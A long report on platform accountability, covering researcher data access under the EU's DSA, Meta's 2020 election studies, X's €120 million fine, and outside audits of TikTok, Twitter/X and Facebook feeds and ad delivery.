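Some working examples exist. German petrol stations have to report their prices in real time to a unit of the federal competition authority, which makes the prices available to websites and apps. Before the 2017 German election, 4,500 volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded what Google showed them when they searched for parties and candidates. Amsterdam began collecting Airbnb listings automatically in 2017 to study the housing market and check whether landlords obeyed the rules on short lets. For more sensitive data, Rieder and Hofmann suggest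 letting researchers run limited programs on a platform's own servers, so the data never leave the company.

This is the most direct answer to the problem of stale audits, but what a platform should report is less clear. A petrol price is one number that everyone understands, while there is no agreed daily measure of whether a feed is good for democracy. Continuous records of what people see could also intrude on their privacy. And if observers notice a sudden change, they still may not be able to tell whether the company or its users caused it.

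Observability also depends on access more than any other remedy does, as Rieder and Hofmann acknowledge. They describe it as a means of regulation rather than an alternative to it. Without a binding law, a platform can decide what its data cover and withdraw them at any time. Rieder and Hofmann complain that companies refuse researchers the data for independent studies, then cite the lack of such studies as evidence that no harm exists.

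### Limits on size, design and use

Ben-Shahar and Schneider decline to offer a single replacement for disclosure, but they suggest defaults that suit most people, a basic option that every seller must offer, and bans on practices that too often end in disaster. A ban protects people whether or not they read or understand anything. The DSA already forbids platforms from showing children advertisements based on profiling, and the AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring.

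The access needed to check compliance with a rule depends on what the rule forbids. Anyone with an account can check whether a video app still plays the next clip automatically, but checking whether an advertising system has stopped using a child's profile requires inside access or a very well-designed outside test.

A limit on size raises the same issue. Breaking up a platform would reduce the number of people affected by one ranking system, and outsiders could easily confirm the breakup, but each successor's feed could be as opaque as before. The size of AI models is usually measured by the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. This triggers extra duties rather than a ban, and the Act relies on the developer to notify the European Commission.

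Lawmakers also need evidence to choose sensible limits. Rieder and Hofmann mention political micro-targeting and face recognition as technologies a society might prohibit, and say that a ban requires robust evidence of harm. For platforms, the companies hold much of that evidence.

### Liability

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. If a company must pay for the harm its system causes, it has a reason to find the cheapest effective way to prevent that harm, and it knows the system better than any regulator. No auditor has to approve the design in advance. A victim who sues may also obtain documents that no disclosure law would have produced, as happened in the 1990s when lawsuits against American tobacco companies made millions of internal documents public.

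The victim first has to show that the system caused the harm, and the evidence is usually inside the company. Shen and colleagues note that copyright, privacy and discrimination claims over AI training depend on verified evidence of how the developer used the data. Liability can also discourage disclosure. A developer that fully describes its training data under AB 2013 may give copyright owners the basis for a lawsuit. A developer that doesn't risks civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the California law the state would probably use to enforce the duty, and it could reasonably decide that this would cost less.

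The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from December 2026, is meant to correct this imbalance. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. This disclosure duty makes liability more practical. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for harms such as injury and damaged property, but voters cannot use it to claim that a feed has distorted an election.

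## Whether outsiders can get data from Facebook, Twitter and TikTok

Nearly every remedy on either side of this dispute needs data that platforms hold. For years outsiders mostly needed the company's consent to get it, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program request posts in bulk. The company can later restrict the API, charge for it or close it. The EU has since made access a legal right, but by mid-September 2026 no researcher had used that right to obtain a platform's internal data.

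### Access that companies gave and withdrew

Facebook sharply cut the data that outside programs could collect after newspapers reported in 2018 that an app had abused this access. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had built a quiz app that collected the Facebook data of the people who took the quiz and of their friends, and he had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) describes a wider retreat from open APIs after the scandal.

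Facebook then offered academics data on its own terms through Social Science One, a partnership it announced in 2018. Approved researchers received a dataset of links that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of how often users viewed, clicked and shared each one. The dataset excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares, and Facebook added random noise to protect users' privacy.

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset also left out about half of its American users. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the dataset covered only people who engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings, and academics had been using it for two years. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) describes how Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when the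 numbers did not match a report Facebook had published that August. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised. The mistake may well have been honest, but it would have been very hard to find without a second set of figures to compare with the dataset.

Other researchers collected data from volunteers instead of from Facebook. New York University's Ad Observatory gave people a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying it had to protect privacy under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency replied publicly that the settlement did not require this. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, used a similar tool to study which posts Instagram put at the top of people's feeds. It ended the project in July 2021 after a threat from Facebook. Small organisations can rarely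 afford a lawsuit against a company that size.

Twitter had been the most useful platform for researchers because so much of its data was open. In February 2023 it ended free access, which halted many research projects and shut down tools such as Botometer, which estimated whether an account was automated. Burnat and Davidson put the free allowance in 2018 at about 50 million tweets a day. By 2024 researchers could pay $5,000 a month for two million tweets, about an hour's worth of the 2018 allowance.

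In August 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is free, but applicants need the backing of an eligible institution and must apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan. TikTok never offered much open access. It launched a research API in 2023, first for American institutions and later for European ones. Burnat and Davidson cite studies that found serious problems with the quality of the API's data around the 2024 European elections.

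### The 2020 election studies

Meta's most ambitious research partnership let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Some users, for instance, agreed to deactivate their accounts, and others received a chronological feed. The first four of about 17 planned papers appeared in July 2023. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

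The project had its own independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat through more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewed people on both sides. In Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), an interview about his findings, he confirmed that the academics took no money from Meta, chose the methods and had the final say on what the results meant. But Meta controlled a good deal:

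- It paid for the research.
- Its own staff handled the raw data on individual users, while the academics checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen.
- It could block work on privacy or legal grounds.
- It allowed tests of existing options, such as a chronological feed, but would not let the academics invent new designs for Facebook to try.
- It steered the order of the papers. The experiments came first, and Meta's researchers had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects.

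Wagner doesn't think the order proves bad faith, since experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish. Meta refused one team's request for network data, which records who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, because another team in the project was working with some. Wagner accepts that this may have been a misunderstanding, though former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

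Wagner concluded that the studies are rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project is not a model for others because it rested on "independence by permission". Meta did not control the conclusions. It wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, but held it back when the academics objected. Wagner and *Science* both thought the statement, which played down Facebook's role in polarisation, claimed more than the papers showed.

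A more serious problem emerged in 2024 with an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues had published in *Science*. The experiment compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed. The paper did not report that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during those months, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used the link dataset that Facebook had created for Social Science One to estimate their effect. It found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

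For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained roughly 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). That is still less than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%.

Neither assumption is safe. Bagchi and colleagues note that the periods don't match exactly, that the two studies define untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given a different result. That is a reasonable defence, because the experiment did measure the feed people had at the time. But readers who wanted to know about Facebook's usual feed could not tell from the paper that this one was unusual.

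Academics had registered the experiment's design in advance so that nobody could adjust it to suit the results, but platforms don't register changes to their ranking. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are watching. They want platforms to disclose major changes consistently. Since 2022, Facebook has not updated the dataset they used, so nobody could repeat their check on a more recent election.

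### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines.

The public-data route has applied since 2023. A researcher applies directly to the platform, which decides whether to grant access. The route covers data that people can already see in the platform's app or on its website, such as posts and the number of likes, including real-time data where technically possible. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and use it only for research that helps to identify or understand systemic risks in the EU.

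The vetted-researcher route covers internal data. Researchers might ask how a platform profiles its users, which posts it has flagged as harmful, or what it learned from A/B tests, in which it shows randomly chosen users different versions of a feature. The test results could be especially valuable, because they may already contain the experiment that an outsider would need to establish what a ranking system causes. This route had to wait for detailed rules, which the European Commission set out in July 2025 in a supplementary law called a delegated act. Applications opened on 28 October 2025 and go through these steps:

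1. The researcher, who must belong to a research organisation, applies through an EU portal, with a separate application for each platform.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, assesses the application. The researcher's own regulator can help, but the decision belongs to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
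3. The regulator checks that the project concerns a systemic risk or the platform's response to one, that it needs the data, and that the researcher is independent, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative. The regulator decides, and the two sides can try mediation.
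6. The platform provides the data, and the regulator can withdraw access if the researcher breaks the conditions.

A platform that thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data may have to challenge the request in court, according to an Irish legal briefing on Mondaq.

### How many requests have succeeded

No application for internal data had succeeded by 16 September 2026, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller works at GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026).

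DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is one team's account of applying for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot that covered the procedure in detail. The team reports that the Irish regulator replied almost four months later, on 19 February 2026, and that the application failed on five of seven conditions. If a team this well prepared fails so many, the conditions are probably either very demanding or hard to understand from the guidance.

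These applications have stalled with the regulators, before the platforms have had to hand over any data. Some of the delay is probably normal for a new procedure, since Weller describes regulators going through several rounds with applicants. But researchers also have to specify data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and superficial. The former Meta employees Wagner cites described a similar problem, that researchers get only what they know to ask for.

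Platforms differ widely in how often they approve researchers' applications for public data. A tracker at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin collects researchers' reports on their applications. According to Snurblog, Bruns's research blog, X rejected about three quarters of the applications reported, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The researchers who report may not be typical, and approval doesn't guarantee good data, as the problems with TikTok's API show.

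### The fine on X, and the cases against Meta and TikTok

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, sets out the three breaches. X sold blue checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The advertisement archive was slow and unreliable, and it omitted basic information such as an advertisement's content and the legal entity that paid for it, so researchers couldn't use it properly to look for scams or covert political campaigns.

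Obstructing researchers accounted for €40 million of X's fine. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) describe the evidence, using a copy of the decision published by a committee of the US House of Representatives. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Only three employees handled requests, all part-time. X often asked an applicant for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another.

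X had also read the law very narrowly. It turned away researchers outside the EU, and it argued that a study of how bad actors used X did not concern a systemic risk because the study was not about X's design. The Commission rejected both positions. It decided that researchers don't need a university post to get public data, and that platforms can't charge them if the fee restricts their research. It also found X's ban on scraping unlawful when applied to eligible researchers. These researchers don't need permission before they scrape, though a platform may block them until they show that they qualify.

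X had to propose remedies, and the Commission accepted a revised plan on 15 July 2026. X promised free API access in generous volumes, faster decisions, terms of service that allow eligible researchers to scrape, and a better advertisement archive. MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall, and that X has six months to carry it out. Samuel (2026) points out in *X's Data Access Remedies* that researchers can test the promises only by applying again. X's court challenge to the decision was still pending at the end of July, and a win could undo some of the obligations.

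Researchers can also sue. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, first took X to court over data on the 2025 German election and lost because the judges thought it had waited too long. It tried again over Hungary's election of 12 April 2026, this time setting X strict deadlines. A lower court said the case did not belong in Germany, but on 17 February Berlin's Higher Regional Court ordered X to provide public data through its API, without quota limits, until 30 June. The winning side's account, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), stresses that under the ruling researchers themselves hold the right to public data, so they need not wait for the Commission to act, and that they can sue where they work instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. However, other German courts don't have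 to follow the ruling, and it came less than eight weeks before the Hungarian vote.

Researchers wanted data from X on the reach and engagement of posts about Hungary's election, and a German court ordered X to grant access. Elon Musk responded that X was already publishing its algorithm and that he was not sure what more the researchers wanted, according to The Standard's *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*. X's published code doesn't contain the reach and engagement data.

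In October 2025 the Commission also issued preliminary findings that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for requesting public data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A company can contest such findings or settle by offering binding commitments. TikTok settled a separate case about its advertisement archive by agreeing to show each advertisement in full and update the archive more quickly.

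In late 2026, Meta made binding commitments on another part of the October findings, about how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. The commitments don't cover researcher access. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the Commission closed two other lines of inquiry and is still investigating whether Meta provides an adequate tool for monitoring elections in real time. Many researchers had used CrowdTangle for this.

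Article 40 may soon matter for AI models too. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. That status carries the same data duties.

### Privacy and trade secrets

While the Commission was preparing the delegated act, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Kogan's misuse of Facebook data makes this concern hard to dismiss, especially because he was an academic. Even public posts can reveal a lot about someone's politics or health once a researcher has collected thousands of them. Internal data can also expose a company's plans to competitors. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes industry fears of "fishing expeditions", broad requests with no clear research question. Researchers reply that they can't specify exactly which data they need when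 they are looking for a risk that nobody has identified yet.

The platforms' own sales of data make it difficult to maintain that the data are too sensitive to share at all. While Twitter was closing its free access, it offered commercial customers a full stream of posts for about $42,000 a month. Burnat and Davidson conclude that companies restrict researchers for economic rather than ethical reasons. The sales don't prove this, since a company might accept a risk for money that it wouldn't accept for nothing.

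Technical methods can solve most of the privacy problem. A platform can add noise to the data, as Facebook did for Social Science One, though this can hide what happens to small groups, such as speakers of a minority language. A platform can also let researchers analyse data in a secure environment from which they can take only summary results, or run a researcher's program on its own servers, as Rieder and Hofmann suggest. The regulator can choose among these methods for each request, which should also protect many trade secrets without denying researchers access.

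Companies can still delay disclosure by claiming confidentiality. Amazon won a temporary order that suspended its duty to publish information about its advertisers, and the Commission had to appeal to the EU's Court of Justice to overturn it.

Secure environments also let the company decide what goes into the dataset, and a researcher who sees only summaries is less likely to notice that half the users are missing. One remedy would be to recruit volunteers to donate copies of their own data, which the GDPR entitles them to request. The regulator could then check whether the platform's dataset contains the same activity.

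## What outside tests of feeds and advertising systems have shown

Researchers who can't get a platform's internal data can test it from outside, and some of the best evidence about feeds comes from teams that worked without the company's cooperation. What a test can prove depends mostly on what the researcher controls.

| Method | What the researcher controls | What it can show | Main weakness |
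|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | Everything the account does | How the platform responds to a particular behaviour | A script is not a person |
| Data donated by users | Only whom to ask | What real people saw | Volunteers may be unusual, and the data rarely show causes |
| Browser extension that reorders a feed | The order of posts on a real person's screen | How a change to the feed affects people | It usually works only on computers, while most people use phones |
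| Advertisements bought as probes | Content, budget and intended audience | Whether the platform steers advertisements to different people | It covers only the advertisements that the researcher buys |
| Randomised trial inside the company | The kind of feed each user gets | What ranking does to the posts people see | The company decides what to test and publish |

### Test accounts

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of automated TikTok accounts, each programmed to spend longer on videos about certain subjects. In less than half an hour, TikTok was showing a stream of depressing videos to an account that lingered on sad ones. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) reports that Finnish researchers repeated the experiment in December 2021 and found no such "rabbit hole". Around the same time, Der Spiegel reported on internal TikTok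 documents which said that the feed held back some videos a user would like, because a little frustration made the app more addictive.

Both experiments may have been accurate. A feed responds to what an account has done before and to what other users are doing, so nobody can run exactly the same test twice. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits that used test accounts and found that their results often held only in the short term. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, warn that small choices, such as session length, can change an audit's conclusions. Most test accounts run in a computer's browser because phone apps are much harder to automate, but the app may rank videos differently.

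Results from test accounts can still apply to people. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used data from real TikTok users and confirmed patterns that an earlier team had found with automated accounts. Test accounts are especially good for isolating which behaviour a feed responds to, because researchers can change one thing at a time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found that watching videos changed the feed more than following their creators did. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective way to remove a topic, but that the topic often took over the feed again once the account stopped marking them. Personalisation also affects comments. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) reports that different accounts saw nearly the same comments under a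 video, but in a very different order on a quarter of the videos.

Evidence from test accounts is most convincing when a platform makes claims about the account itself. TikTok gives users reasons for its recommendations, and *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared these reasons with what its test accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet the explanations for 34% of the videos recommended to it included "You commented on similar videos".

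Because the researchers knew the scripted account's complete history, they could show that TikTok's stated reason for recommending the videos was false without seeing any code. The usual objection that a script is not a person therefore doesn't apply here. The researchers couldn't tell from this why TikTok had recommended the videos, or how the false reason came to appear. Solarova and colleagues point out that an auditor who uses a platform's explanations as evidence of its compliance may be relying on inaccurate information from the system being audited.

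### What users can contribute

Some problems are simple enough for any user to demonstrate. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and the software that cropped images for the timeline cut Obama out. After many people shared the example, Twitter switched the software off. Later tests confirmed that it favoured some skin tones.

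Users are less likely to notice a problem when each sees only part of it. A woman who never receives a job advertisement doesn't know that men received it. Researchers can combine what many users saw, either through a browser plugin or by asking people to donate their own data. Clément Henin, a researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, prefers donated data because only people keen on auditing will install a plugin. But people who donate data are also volunteers, and outsiders often know too little about a platform's users to judge how typical those volunteers are.

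Even an unrepresentative group of users can provide evidence that contradicts a company's claims. Hacohen (2023), in *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing*, argues that data from users are valuable because the platform doesn't control them, and suggests comparing a platform's official policy on removing posts with the removals users experience. A few hundred removals that broke the policy would be worth investigating, although they couldn't show how common such removals were.

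### How many accounts a test needs

Suppose researchers suspect that a ranked feed raises one party's share of political posts from 50% to 52%. They plan to compare a group of accounts on the ranked feed with another group on a chronological feed. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference if it exists. If every post were independent of the others, each group would need this many posts:

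n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. With p₁ = 0.50 and p₂ = 0.52, n is about 9,800. At 100 posts per account, 98 accounts per group would seem to be enough.

But posts in the same feed are not independent, because a person who follows one Labour politician probably follows others. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the sample size by a "design effect". If the correlation between posts within an account is 0.05, and each account supplies 100 posts, the design effect is 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95. The researchers then need about 58,300 posts per group, or 584 accounts instead of 98.

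Collecting more posts from each account barely helps. With 1,000 posts per account, the researchers would still need about 500 accounts in each group. A test with 20 accounts per group and 100 posts per account could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, but not much less. A small audit that finds no political bias may have been too small to detect it.

A better design records both feeds for the same person, which largely cancels out differences between people. Two of the main studies of Twitter used this design.

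### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Twitter's own trial had no shortage of accounts. The group it kept on a chronological feed was 1% of all users, and *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* compared it with a sample of 4% of the others. Between 1 April and 15 August 2020, Huszár and his co-authors followed tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second, and calculated:

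amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

A value of 100% means the ranked feed doubled a party's reach. In Canada the figure was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The right had a statistically significant advantage in all of the seven countries except Germany. Contrary to a common belief about feeds, the ranked feed generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones in the same country.

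When the team looked at individual politicians, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party share some of their audience. In a hypothetical example, two parties have two politicians each. On the chronological feed, each politician reaches 100 people whom no other politician reaches, so each party reaches 200. The ranked feed doubles each politician's reach to 200. If the first party's politicians both reach the same 200 people, their party's reach stays at 200. If the second party's politicians reach 400 different people between them, their party's reach doubles. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether a political neutrality rule applied to politicians or to parties before anyone could test compliance.

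The trial probably understates the effect of ranking. People on the chronological feed still saw tweets that other users had found through the ranked feed and passed on, which made the two groups more alike. Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system changed over the years of the trial.

Twitter's ranked feed also amplified non-political tweets. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American users in February 2023 without Twitter's help. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

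Milli and colleagues measured the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD). By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the writer's political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers felt worse about their own political opponents after reading them (0.17 SD). Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they valued the political ones less than those in the chronological feed (0.18 SD).

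This is good evidence that a system designed to predict engagement can give people political posts they don't want. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study covered only one point in time. The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because the ranked feed influences which accounts people follow and what those accounts post.

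### Whether a feed changes people's opinions

A feed can be full of angry posts without changing anyone's mind, so researchers have to change the feed for some people and compare them with others to find out whether it affects their opinions.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X without the company's cooperation. *Science* published the experiment in 2025. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used X in a browser for ten days in the summer of 2024, with an extension that worked as follows:

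1. When a participant opened the feed, the extension intercepted it and sent the posts to the researchers' server.
2. A language model scored each political post on eight measures, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence.
3. The system flagged posts that met at least four of the eight.
4. After three days without any changes, it moved flagged posts down the feed for one treatment group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

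Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer of the flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, which makes the changes sound more dramatic than they are. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny, and nobody knows how long it lasts.

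Still, about three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents. But the researchers compared X's feed only with altered versions of it, so they didn't test whether X's ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would.

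Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared X's ranked feed with its chronological feed in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. X lets users choose between the two, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds, and 4,965 of them completed the study after an average of seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed before the study began.

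People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved to the right on several issues compared with those who stayed put:

| Measure | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

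Switching in the opposite direction did not significantly affect political attitudes. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues think this asymmetry arises because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after leaving it. This could also explain why Meta's 2020 election experiment found that switching to a chronological feed had no effect on political attitudes. That experiment only took people off the ranked feed, where they may have spent years choosing whom to follow. If so, it tested whether leaving the ranked feed undoes its influence, and its result is not evidence that the feed had no influence.

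The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, and may be easier to influence. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stuck to the assigned feed, and X could have changed its ranking during the study without telling anyone. The effect may also vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed and estimates that it would reduce retweeting on average but increase it in about a third of months.

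Hundreds of participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in their chronological and ranked feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. X's ranking favoured conservative posts relative to the chronological feed, though these users still saw nearly twice as many liberal ones. The biggest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one.

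### Advertisements as probes

Advertisers have much more control than ordinary users. They write the advertisement, set its budget, choose who may see it, and receive a report on who did. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) used this control and reporting to study Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*, spending over $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements.

A skewed audience can result from rival advertisers' bids or from Facebook's own prediction of how relevant the advertisement is to each person. The researchers separated these causes by changing one thing at a time:

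- **Budget.** Identical advertisements with very low budgets reached an audience that was over 55% male, and with high budgets the audience was under 45% male. This fits the idea that advertisers compete harder to reach women.
- **Content.** With the same target audience, an advertisement about bodybuilding reached over 80% men and one about cosmetics reached over 90% women.
- **Facebook's prediction.** The researchers made images over 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while software could still read the picture. Facebook still delivered stereotypically male and female images to different audiences.

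People couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and using the result to choose the audience. The advertisements used to learn this cost only a few thousand dollars.

The researchers then advertised real jobs and housing. Advertisements for three kinds of job had the same target audience, but those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The audience for some housing advertisements was over 72% Black, while for others it was about 51% Black. Facebook did not report its users' race, so the researchers had to infer it using public voter records. They caution that results from their own advertisements can't show how Facebook delivers housing or job advertisements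 in general.

Fewer women than men may be qualified for a job, so a skewed audience isn't necessarily evidence of discrimination. Imana and colleagues say their 2021 study took account of job qualifications and used data on the gender of several companies' existing employees. They concluded that the delivery was discriminatory as well as skewed. By their account, this result came eight years after the first evidence of biased delivery, in 2013. The method doesn't transfer easily to housing or to race, since each would need different outside data.

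### The Meta housing settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook in 2019 over discrimination in housing advertisements. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed, but Ali and colleagues published such evidence within days. The Justice Department took over the case and settled it with Meta in June 2022.

Under the settlement, Meta agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that reduces differences between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who see it. The system compares the two groups by sex and estimated race while the advertisement runs, and adjusts delivery if they differ too much. An outside reviewer checks Meta's results against agreed targets, and a federal court was to oversee the arrangement until June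 2026. Meta also said it would extend the system to advertisements for jobs and credit.

This is one of the clearest cases in which a problem that outsiders could measure led to a remedy that somebody could check. The remedy needed much more access than the original research, because only Meta knows who was eligible to see each housing advertisement on its platforms and who saw it. The remedy also aims only to match the audience the advertiser chose. If that audience is already mostly white, the system can match it perfectly and still show the advertisement mostly to white people.

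### What X's code releases add

Twitter first published much of its ranking code in March 2023, a few months before the *Nature* experiment. The code showed where the feed got its posts and how it filtered them. The ranking model predicted ten kinds of engagement, and a related file gave the weight of each. Readers also found labels for whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company said it used these labels only to collect statistics, and it soon removed them.

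The release left out the trained model and its training data, so nobody could run the code to reproduce a real person's feed, or tell from reading it that the feed would more than halve the share of posts from news organisations. That drop has at least two possible explanations. Readers may leave X to read an article instead of replying to the post, so the model predicts little engagement, or X may have deliberately reduced the reach of posts with links. The experiment measured the drop accurately but can't show which explanation is right.

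The 2026 releases, which include a miniature model and new weights, show the general design and what X says it rewards, but not what the full-size model has learned about posts or people. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that X runs the code and weights it publishes.

Published code is more useful when researchers combine it with outside tests. For example, X cut the value of a reply in August 2026, which should have made posts that start arguments less prominent. A team already recording volunteers' feeds could test this by comparing the weeks before and after the change. If it found no difference, it would have reason to ask whether X had really made the change or whether another part of the system had cancelled it out.

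### Questions for outsiders and questions for insiders

Outside tests can settle whether a platform does a particular thing. The TikTok study used only one account to show that an explanation was false. Ali and colleagues chose their own advertisements, so they could show that Facebook delivered them to different groups. A regulator could act on findings like these without reading any code. Outsiders can also measure how a feed affects people if they can recruit enough participants and the platform offers a setting to randomise or a browser version to alter.

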